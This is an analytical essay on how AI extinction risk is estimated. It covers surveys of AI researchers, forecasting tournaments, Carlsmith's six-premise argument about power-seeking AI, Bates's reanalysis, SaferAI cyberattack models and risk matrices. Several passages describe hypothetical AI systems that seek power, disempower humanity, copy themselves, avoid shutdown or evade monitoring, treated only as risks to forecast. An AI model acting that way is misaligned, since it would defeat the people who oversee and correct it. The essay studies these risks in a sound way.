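| The same outcome caused by inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same outcome caused by AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

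The question about losing control of AI describes a narrower event than the general question, because AI could also cause extinction in other ways. Its median answer was nevertheless twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. The doubling also exaggerates the difference between the two sets of answers. People like round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a median can jump from one to the other when only a few answers change. The share of people who gave at least 10% differed by just four percentage points, which could be chance.

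The mean answer to the question about extremely bad outcomes was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general version of the extinction question. This is odd because the first question assumes that very powerful machines exist, which ought to raise the probability of disaster, and "extremely bad" could cover more than extinction and disempowerment. Respondents may have given the lower answer because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which left less for the worst one.

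The result also depends on which average is reported. Between 2022 and 2023 the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%, where it had been in 2016. A journalist could have cited the same survey to report either that researchers had become much less worried or that their view had not changed. Neither average shows how far people disagree. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, went back to the 1,321 answers to the general version and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

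Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of dates. The forecasts for every task and every occupation were 69 years apart, and Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. They don't know why. People who got the occupations question had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Considering the hardest cases first may have led them to give later dates.

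The answer format also affected the estimates. Half of the researchers received a set of future years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The other half received the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and gave a number of years for each. For machines that outperform people at every task, the first group put the 50% point 34 years away and the second put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues conclude that if such small changes have such large effects, even the combined answer to any one question may be a poor guide to the truth.

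### The people who did not answer

In 2022, only 149 people answered the general version of the extinction question. Another 162 answered a version about humans failing to control AI. Its median answer was 10%, which people later cited as a claim about half of all AI researchers. Some critics inferred from numbers like these that most participants had refused to answer.

Grace replies that the missing participants never saw the question. To fit more questions into a short survey, her team showed most of them to a random 5% to 50% of participants, and a random subset represents the participants as a whole. In 2023, 97% of participants answered the question about extremely bad outcomes and 95% answered some version of the extinction question. Grace calculates that both medians would still be 5% even if the missing participants were the least worried ones. This answers the objection for 2023,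 but the reply is weaker for 2022, when 27% of participants stopped before the end of the survey, where the extinction question appeared.

Random assignment also can't correct for any bias caused by the roughly 85% of researchers who didn't take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes some of them. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many were written from the perspective of people who already feared AI. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation, as she usually does with requests from strangers. She suspected that people who do reply are more junior or especially keen to be heard, and noted that the survey had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part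 but regretted it because the questions named no mechanism by which AI would cause extinction.

Grace's best evidence against a large bias comes from participants who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so enthusiasts for the subject can't account for that figure. Only about 10% of participants called the subject a particular interest. But this evidence doesn't cover people like Dietterich, who stay away because of their views on the subject.

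A rough calculation shows how much unworried people who left the survey could have changed its results. In 2023, 58% of participants gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, so adding just over 16 unworried people for every 100 participants would bring the median below 5%. According to AI Impacts, around 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, which is about 18 people for every 100 who stayed. If all of them were unworried, the median would fall just below 5%, and the share of people giving at least 10% would fall from 38% to about 32%. They probably weren't all unworried, since many people leave surveys because they are busy. Still, the finding that many researchers see a serious risk is more certain than the exact figure of 5%.

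The bias could also be in the opposite direction. People who had studied in Asia were less likely to take part, but those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, raises the possibility that such surveys attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about what AI will achieve.

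### Paying people to persuade each other

Survey participants spend a few minutes on a question, and nobody asks them to defend their answers. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was an attempt to get more carefully considered forecasts. Roughly half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people selected for an accurate record on short-term and mostly geopolitical questions. The other half were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. Participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and debated in mixed teams. The organisers could not yet reward accuracy about 2100, so they offered bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

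The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3%, and the median general expert on existential risk gave 4.75%. The 3% figure is especially uncertain because only about 30 AI experts answered. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49% to 10%, so another group of similar experts could easily have produced a median of 1% or 8%. Individuals within the groups disagreed even more. Among superforecasters' nonzero estimates, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest.

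The experts were not a random sample of their fields either, as readers pointed out in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which presented the results. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people consider AI a leading threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

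Few participants changed their minds over four months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if people weighed evidence impartially, but less so if they looked for support for what they already believed, especially on questions where they wouldn't soon be proved wrong. Consistent with the second explanation, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. Some participants gave a more mundane explanation in the comments. They had argued in written threads with a dozen mostly anonymous users, and often waited so long for a reply that they forgot the question.

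The organisers also surveyed college graduates, using two ways of asking about extinction. Some people gave percentages. Others first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's answers were lower by nearly six orders of magnitude, roughly the gap between 5% and 1 in 20 million. Because that group got both the examples and the new format, it is unclear from this test which one made the difference.

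Experts might not react as strongly. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, since most of the experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader replied that even a thousandfold drop would drastically change the assessment of the risk. Grace doubts that the problem affects her survey much. She argues that someone who believes the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would get to 5%. This is a good argument about people who have a number in mind before they read the question. But the experiment suggests that many members of the public don't have one, and Grace's results on dates suggest that some researchers don't either.

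### What the short-term questions showed

The tournament also included forecasts with much nearer deadlines, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI progressed faster than either domain experts or superforecasters expected. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%.

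This is not enough reason to trust the experts on extinction too, because they did worse than superforecasters on some climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were much more accurate than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in neither group could beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than that rule.

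The organisers had hoped to learn whose long-run estimates to believe. They found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100. More questions will resolve in 2030, but even those won't directly test skill at forecasting extinction.

### Two groups chosen to disagree

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and AI as the only subject. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried domain experts. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, held video calls and learned to summarise each other's arguments well.

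At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10% and the median worried participant put it at 25%, the 250-fold difference that Lohn cites. By the end the figures were 0.12% and 20%, still about 170-fold apart. Many participants attributed changes in their views to something other than the arguments made during the project. The size of the gap is a poor measure of how far experts in general disagree, because the institute had recruited people for their disagreement. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and members of the effective altruism community had suggested the worried participants. The persistence of the gap after so much discussion is more informative than its size.

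Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried. Different expectations about AI's abilities therefore don't explain their disagreement, and the surprisingly fast progress in mathematics and on benchmarks can't settle it on its own. They differed over what would follow from those abilities. The worried group's median date for AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

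The two groups' dates rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried participants started from cases in which the arrival of a more intelligent species was a disaster for others, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. Each side can defend its choice of precedent, and counting past events does not show which precedent applies to AI.

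The participants also searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their views closer together. One of the strongest candidates was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But they expected even a leading question like this to close only about 5% of the gap.

The gap between the groups almost closed when the institute asked for the chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would have severe negative effects such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. The worried participants expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole thousand years. An official who heard only the answers about 2100 would therefore see much more disagreement than one who heard only the answers about the next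 thousand years.

### Two audiences in 2026

Who is surveyed can affect the result more than anything else. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in existential risk work, polled attendees beforehand. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median in the survey of AI researchers. The summit question covered all causes, not only AI, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Self-selection is a more important difference, because people seldom make a career of preventing a catastrophe they consider very unlikely, as the organisers acknowledged.

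The attendees had different events in mind. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

At the Harvard event of March 2026, the organisers' second question was whether the audience agreed with a statement first published by the Center for AI Safety in 2023, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the event, 93% agreed. Pollsters had used the same sentence with American voters in 2023, when 70% agreed, and with Harvard undergraduates in 2024, when about 40% did. Because the wording was the same each time, it can't explain the differences between these audiences. The passing of time may explain some of them, but it can't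 explain why the students in 2024 agreed less than the voters had a year before.

The Harvard results also show how quickly such a figure can move. The audience heard a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, whose book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, followed by a moderated conversation and questions. The median estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, although 61% of the 89 people who answered both before and after chose the same band again, and the mean rose by only about six points. Because each band is twenty points wide, the median can move a whole band when a few people near the middle change their answers.

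*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote with the moderator, reports that people new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had previously heard little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The audience also became more confident in its answers. They had just heard one side's case from a persuasive speaker, and some may have felt pressure to agree, although the poll was anonymous. Surveys taken before the talk and an hour later would both have accurately reported what this audience thought at the time.

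### The newest panel

Comparing different groups at different times can't show whether opinion is changing. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore set up a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In 2026 it repeated a first-round question for the first time (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

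In a later round, held in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 in each of two scenarios. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work.

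Asking this way separates disagreement about the pace of progress from disagreement about the danger. A reader convinced that progress will be rapid can use the 10% without guessing how likely each expert thought rapid progress was. But a reader who sees the 10% without its condition will take it for the experts' overall estimate, and one who sees the 2% will make the opposite mistake. These figures also don't show that worry has grown since the 2022 tournament, because killing a tenth of humanity is a much lower threshold than extinction.

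Which group gives the higher probability also depends on the size of the event. The institute asked about a far smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster put this at 70%, the median expert at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%. Superforecasters are known as sceptics about AI risk because of their answers on extinction, but that reputation does not apply to accidents and cyberattacks.

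Even the organisers of a forecasting panel can misread what their question asked. In an early round of its LEAP panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for a metaprediction, a forecast of other people's later judgement, instead of the probability of an event. After readers objected to how *Introducing LEAP* presented the answers, the institute revised both that post and its report.

Language models answer the question more consistently than any of these groups did. Kauk put the general version of the AI Impacts question to 241 models, five times at each setting. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones. But 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models probably echo published opinion, including such polls. Treating their agreement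 as confirmation of the surveys may therefore count the same answers twice. The narrow range also suggests a consensus that the human respondents never had, which gives the estimate undue authority.

### What the 5% can be used for

Grace defends her surveys on the modest ground that they show some people who work on AI do worry about extinction. People used to assume that none did, which would have been a reasonable source of comfort to the public if true. Her conclusion holds despite objections about wording and missing participants, since even after the pessimistic adjustment for people who looked at the questions and left, about a third of researchers would still give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. She also thinks the exact numbers are rough, and that they give more reason to study the problem urgently than to act on the figures themselves.

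The 5% figure is the median answer from AI researchers who chose to respond to a particular question in October 2023, and their answers varied widely. To use it as the probability of catastrophe in a cost-benefit calculation, an official needs some further reason to believe that the group's median is close to the truth. Neither the surveys nor the scoring of the tournament has yet provided such a reason, either for the 5% or for the superforecasters' 0.38%.

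## Does breaking a catastrophe into steps make its probability more reliable?

Survey respondents can give a probability without explaining how they reached it. Analysts who want to see the reasoning often split a catastrophe into steps, estimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. The best-known example for AI is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which estimates the probability by 2070 of one kind of disaster, in which people lose control of AI systems that seek power.

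### Carlsmith's six premises

The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Each probability in the table is the chance that a premise is true if all the earlier ones are. The last two columns show the final probability if that one probability is ten percentage points lower or higher.

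| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Answer if 10 points lower | Answer if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
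| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

Multiplying the six original figures gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith reports as about 5%. No single change in the table moves the answer by much more than one percentage point. But if all six probabilities fall by ten points, the answer is 1.6%, and if they all rise by ten points (the last one only to 100%), it is 12.7%. Two people could differ by at most twenty points on each premise and still reach answers that differ almost eightfold. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave answers from about 1% to about 40%. He also says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking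 about.

Carlsmith gave some of his six figures much more thought than others. He gives several reasons for doubting premise 4, including that smaller accidents would probably give people a warning and that companies have strong incentives to avoid mistakes on this scale. He says he hadn't thought very much about premise 6, the one he was most sure of. Readers can see these differences and substitute their own figures, which they can't do with a survey median.

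In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but his note gave no new figures for the premises. A reader impressed by AI progress since 2021 might treat the first two premises as certain, which raises the estimate to 9.9%. Leaving those two unchanged and raising premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 55% gives 9.7%. The first change would mean that dangerous systems are more likely to be built, and the second that they are harder to make safe and to stop. The two changes call for different responses, and readers can't tell from the revised estimate alone which one Carlsmith had in mind.

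Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. Nate Soares's came to more than 77%, about 15 times Carlsmith's original figure. Soares gave the first premise 85%, which explains little of the gap. The rest comes from the chance of catastrophe once such systems are possible, which is 90% on Soares's figures and 8% on Carlsmith's. Soares expected governments and companies to respond so incompetently that they would fail even if the technical problem were not very hard. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave 0.38%, far below either figure, but they were estimating extinction, which is a narrower outcome, and were not working from these premises.

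### How the choice of steps affects the answer

In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, for a combined chance of 1.6%. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal suggests that the most likely mistake was ignoring the connection between stages, since a candidate who survives the early ones has shown strengths that also help later. With chances of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% for the successive stages, the estimate would have been 14%.

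People can easily make the same error with Carlsmith's premises. To estimate premise 5, a person has to imagine a world in which safety has turned out to be hard and AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's precautions. Somebody who keeps picturing the world they expect will give too low a figure. People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so each extra premise tends to lower the final estimate. A commenter in *Reviews of is power seeking AI an existential risk* imagines adding ten near-certain conditions, such as the universe not having been destroyed. If the forecaster is too modest to give any of them more than 99%, together they lower the estimate by about a tenth.

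Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith accepts the danger but replies, in a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, that refusing to break a claim into parts can hide how many things must happen for it to be true. A person who imagines an AI takeover may find it vivid and forget that it requires a long series of failures. titotal makes a similar point about elections, where outsiders who lead early polls usually fail at some later stage.

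As a check, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again give about 5%. The agreement is weak support for the estimate, because he chose the new figures after getting used to the old ones and was trying to keep the two sets consistent. A better test would be to give each version to different people who had seen neither.

Soares objected to the direction of the argument as well as its length. Carlsmith lists things that must go wrong for humanity to lose control, so doubt about any of them lowers the estimated risk. An analyst could instead list things that must go right, and doubt about any of those would raise it. If safety requires six successes and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, humanity has only a 26% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Carlsmith also restated his argument in positive terms, but he did so by negating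 the same six premises, so the chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe has to come out at about 95%. The restatement may reduce the effects of wording, but it doesn't address Soares's objection that a different set of conditions determines the outcome.

Any list of steps also leaves out other routes to the same end. Developers might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity despite having little incentive to. Carlsmith therefore regards the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI and would add a percentage point or two. But he also suspects that specific visions of the future like this one usually turn out wrong, and notes that most of the people he discusses the subject with are unusually worried about it. He tried to allow for both doubts when choosing his probabilities, but readers can't tell from the six figures how much difference that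 made.

### Spreading the uncertainty through the steps

Carlsmith multiplied a single probability for each step. Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, argued in the essay *"Dissolving" AI Risk* that this hides an important effect of uncertainty. Bates asked 42 readers of websites where AI risk is a common topic to estimate a version of Carlsmith's steps, assuming that somebody builds human-level AI. A computer then picked one respondent's answer at random, separately for each step, and multiplied the answers. It did this 5,000 times.

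The results were lopsided because a high answer to one step can't cancel a low answer to another. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves the total at 1.3%. About half of the 5,000 results were below 3%, while around 5% were 50% or higher. Bates's best estimate was 1.6%.

That figure is a geometric mean of odds. An analyst converts each of the n probabilities to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. Very low estimates strongly lower this kind of average. For estimates of 50% and 1%, it is about 9%, whereas the ordinary average is 25.5%.

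Bates borrowed the sampling method from a 2018 paper on why humanity has found no alien civilisations, and several readers objected that it does not carry over to probabilities. An average can mislead when the uncertain quantity is a number of civilisations. If a coin toss decides whether there are ten billion of them or none, the average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance of finding none. When the uncertain quantity is itself a probability, the average is the right figure to use. If a coin toss decides whether a second coin lands heads 99% of the time or 1% of the time, then before either toss the probability that the second coin lands heads is 50%, the ordinary average.

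The risk was above 35% in 7.6% of Bates's simulations. If the simulations represent possible worlds, as Bates intended, that 7.6% alone adds at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall probability of catastrophe, so the total can't be 1.6%. The ordinary average of the simulations was 9.7%. The geometric mean does not give the odds at which someone who believed Bates's distribution should bet. There is a case for using it to combine different people's forecasts of the same event, since it has scored well in tests on questions with known answers.

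Another objection is that randomly mixing different people's answers can lower the average total. If one person answers 10% to all six steps and another answers 99%, their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If their answers are mixed at random, the average total falls below 3%, though neither person has changed their mind. Mixing assumes that a person's answer to one step is unrelated to their answer to the next. Bates called this assumption a major weakness and recalculated the results in reply to readers' questions.

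| How Bates combined the survey answers | Geometric mean of odds | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between respondents | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |
| Answers mixed, after removing the highest and lowest tenth for each step | about 7% | not given |

The same survey therefore supports anything from 1.6% to 17.3%. Bates considered the distribution more important than any average, because a low-risk world and a high-risk world call for different policies and finding out which one we live in would be very valuable. This reasoning is sound and resembles Lohn's point about paying to see the hidden faces of a die. But the distribution came from disagreement among 42 volunteers. It describes how likely various levels of risk are only if the spread of their opinions matches what a well-informed person should believe, which the survey cannot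 establish.

The essay won a $25,000 third prize, according to Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The funder, then called Open Philanthropy, cautioned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The steps are easier to estimate when the harm is already happening. Criminals attack computer networks every day, so analysts have some records of how often they try, how often they succeed and what the damage costs. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025), from a team led by the organisation SaferAI, describes a method for adding the effect of AI to such estimates. AI companies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, whereas this method is meant to estimate the harm that follows.

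Their companion report applies the method to nine types of attack. For each type, the team first estimates four quantities, assuming attackers have no AI: how many groups carry out such attacks, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success causes. The chance of success is broken into further steps, such as getting into a network and running malicious code there. Experts then estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty from the hacking benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench, giving a most likely value and a range. A computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and multiplies them to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

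Modest changes in several factors can multiply into a large change in the total. Suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The annual damage is $50 million. If AI raises all four figures by half, the damage rises to about $253 million. If AI doubles them, it rises to $800 million. Experts who disagree only about whether AI multiplies each figure by 1.5 or by 2 will therefore give damage estimates that differ by a factor of about three.

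*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-round Delphi study of one of the nine attack types, with nine cybersecurity experts. The experts differed greatly in how confident they were about their own uncertainty. They also disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of new attackers AI might create has no such limit. Disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the experts disagreed most about the more capable AI systems, which regulators have most reason to worry about.

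Recruiting experts for all nine types would have taken much longer, so the team also asked language models to answer as experts with different backgrounds. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to the human experts', but they often estimated that AI would have much less effect on quantities, and their estimate of the total risk was lower. The gap widened as the tasks got harder. The simulated experts were also less uncertain than the humans, especially about more capable AI.

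These differences matter because the human panel covered only one attack type. For the others, simulated experts estimated AI's effect, and one human expert checked for implausible values. If the pattern from the one comparison holds for the other attack types, the simulated estimates understate both the risk and the uncertainty. Their narrow range, like that of the language models Kauk questioned about extinction, is not evidence that specialists agree.

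In the models, the AI systems of the time increased the risk for seven of the nine attack types, and AI able to solve every benchmark task would increase it much further. For some types the increase came mainly from additional attacks, and for others from attacks being more successful or more damaging. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, and offer comparisons between and within the models as a demonstration of what the method could do. A mapping from benchmark scores to risk is also useful only until AI systems solve every task, because after that the scores no longer distinguish a dangerous system from a more dangerous one.

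### What nobody has validated

Engineers use the same basic technique to estimate the risk of a nuclear accident. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a catastrophic failure into smaller events, assigned a probability to each and combined them. But engineers can list most of the ways a reactor's parts might fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same isn't true of general-purpose AI, which people use in open-ended settings and which can fail in ways that conceal the failure. The report draws on a workshop of 22 experts, and its authors include Lohn and Murray, who build such models themselves.

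The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on what that is. They list how to validate models, and even which measures to use for judging a model's quality, as open questions. Existing methods for modelling cyberattacks are designed for human attackers whose abilities change slowly. Bayesian networks, diagrams that record how the probability of each event depends on others, can represent the kind of connection that Silver missed. But someone still has to supply the probabilities, and experts find it hard to give well-calibrated ones. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observe that published estimates of AI risk tend to neglect these connections altogether. They leave the task of establishing a validated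 link between laboratory test scores and real-world harm to future research.

The obvious way to validate a model is to compare its forecasts with what happens. If it predicts a tenfold rise in damage from some kind of attack and yearly losses barely change, something in it is wrong. Murray and colleagues see this testability as a major advantage of numbers over vague words like "significantly", but they concede that there is still little data on harm directly traceable to AI. For biological weapons, the lack of recent attacks at least sets an upper limit on the risk so far. Annual losses from cybercrime could be used to test forecasts within a few years, as long as investigators record when attackers used AI.

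### When the steps are worth having

Dividing a risk into steps is most useful when it separates what people know from what they are guessing. Astronomers can estimate the chance that a large asteroid will be on course to hit the Earth, but as titotal points out, nobody has a reliable way to estimate whether humanity would manage to deflect it. A single probability of extinction by asteroid would mix the known part with the guess. With separate figures, a funder can see that more telescope data would do little to reduce the remaining uncertainty.

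Breaking a catastrophe into steps can also show where people disagree. In Bates's survey, self-described experts were more worried overall than other respondents, and almost all of the difference came from one step. The self-described experts thought there was a three in four chance that people would fail to contain a misbehaving AI, while the others thought the chance was about even. Whether people could contain such an AI is a narrower question than whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and researchers can investigate parts of it, for example by testing whether an AI model can copy itself to other computers or evade monitoring.

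Even good data on a step may not help if the catastrophe lies far outside the range of the data. titotal took a statistical pattern fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, extended it to an attack that kills everyone, and got a probability of three in a billion over fifty years. The data covered three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths, and the extrapolation added another seven. A slight downward curve in the trend would have made the answer at least a thousand times smaller. Using ordinary ransomware losses to estimate the chance of a collapse of society would have the same problem.

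Carlsmith estimated every probability in his argument himself, and there are no records against which to check premises 3 to 6. If he was generally too optimistic or too pessimistic, that would affect most of the figures at once. If each of six figures is too high by a factor of 1.5, the product is more than 11 times too high. If each figure is instead equally likely to be too high or too low by that factor, independently of the others, the product is typically off by a factor of less than three. Splitting a forecast into steps therefore improves the total only when the errors in the steps are at least partly independent, or when somebody has evidence that corrects them. Without either, the steps are still worth reading as an argument, but an official who quotes only the 5% is relying on one person's estimate.

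## What can a risk matrix or a scenario grid establish?

Governments and companies often have to compare dozens of dangers, few of which have a chain of estimated steps like Carlsmith's. A risk matrix needs only a rough judgement of each danger's likelihood and severity. The analyst divides likelihood into bands along one side of a table and severity into bands along the other, then gives every cell a priority, usually green, yellow or red. Each danger gets the priority of the cell where its two bands meet. The British Ministry of Defence's guidance, *Safety Risk Matrices*, presents the matrix as a screening tool for deciding which issues to treat first and which to leave for now.

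### How a matrix can reverse a ranking

Suppose a risk matrix has likelihood bands of 0–10% and 10–50%, and a severity band of 100 to 1,000 deaths. A danger with a 9% chance of killing 900 people and a danger with an 11% chance of killing 110 people fall in the same severity band, so the second ranks higher because its likelihood band is higher. But the expected loss, which is the probability times the number of deaths, is 81 deaths for the first danger, almost seven times the roughly 12 for the second.

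Narrower bands make such errors smaller but can't remove them. If two dangers have the same expected loss, the more severe one must be less likely, so points with equal expected loss form a downward-sloping curve on a chart of likelihood against severity. The edges of a matrix's cells are horizontal or vertical, so they can't follow that curve. Changing the measure of risk doesn't help, because even one that gives extra weight to the worst disasters rises with both likelihood and severity, so its curves slope downwards too.

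Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of these tables, and Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the proofs. At a minimum, Cox required that every red danger have a larger expected loss than every green one, so a red cell can't share an edge with a green cell. No cell in the lowest likelihood or severity band can be red either, because a danger there may have a likelihood or severity close to zero. Cox also required that a danger growing in both likelihood and severity pass through another colour between green and red. For a matrix with three bands on each side, only one colouring meets both requirements. The lowest row and column are green, the top corner is red and the other three cells are yellow.

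Even this matrix can rank a green danger below a yellow one that has a smaller expected loss. If both scales run from 0 to 1 in equal bands, a danger with a likelihood of 0.9 and a severity of 0.3 gets a green rating and has an expected loss of 0.27, while one with 0.4 on both scales gets a yellow rating and has an expected loss of 0.16.

Matrices can do much worse when the more severe dangers are also the less likely ones. If a two-by-two matrix splits both scales at 0.5, and each danger's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, every danger rated "medium" has a smaller expected loss than every danger rated "low". For example, a danger with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is rated low and has an expected loss of 0.14, while one with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 is rated medium and has an expected loss of 0.09. Tossing a coin would rank these dangers better, which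 is why Cox says that matrices can be "worse than useless" in such cases. AI risks probably have this pattern to some degree, since AI-assisted fraud is common and a disaster that kills millions would be rare.

Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%, because so many pairs fall in the same cell or in cells whose ranges overlap. And he found that analysts can't assign a severity band objectively when the outcome is uncertain. An attempt to make a pathogen with AI's help might harm nobody or kill millions. Two analysts who agree on all the probabilities could still choose different bands if one rates the typical outcome and the other the worst.

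### How 272 experts rated 24 AI risks

The Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* avoided this last problem. For each risk, experts spread 100 percentage points over five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic, instead of picking one level. They could therefore record that a risk would probably be mild but might be disastrous.

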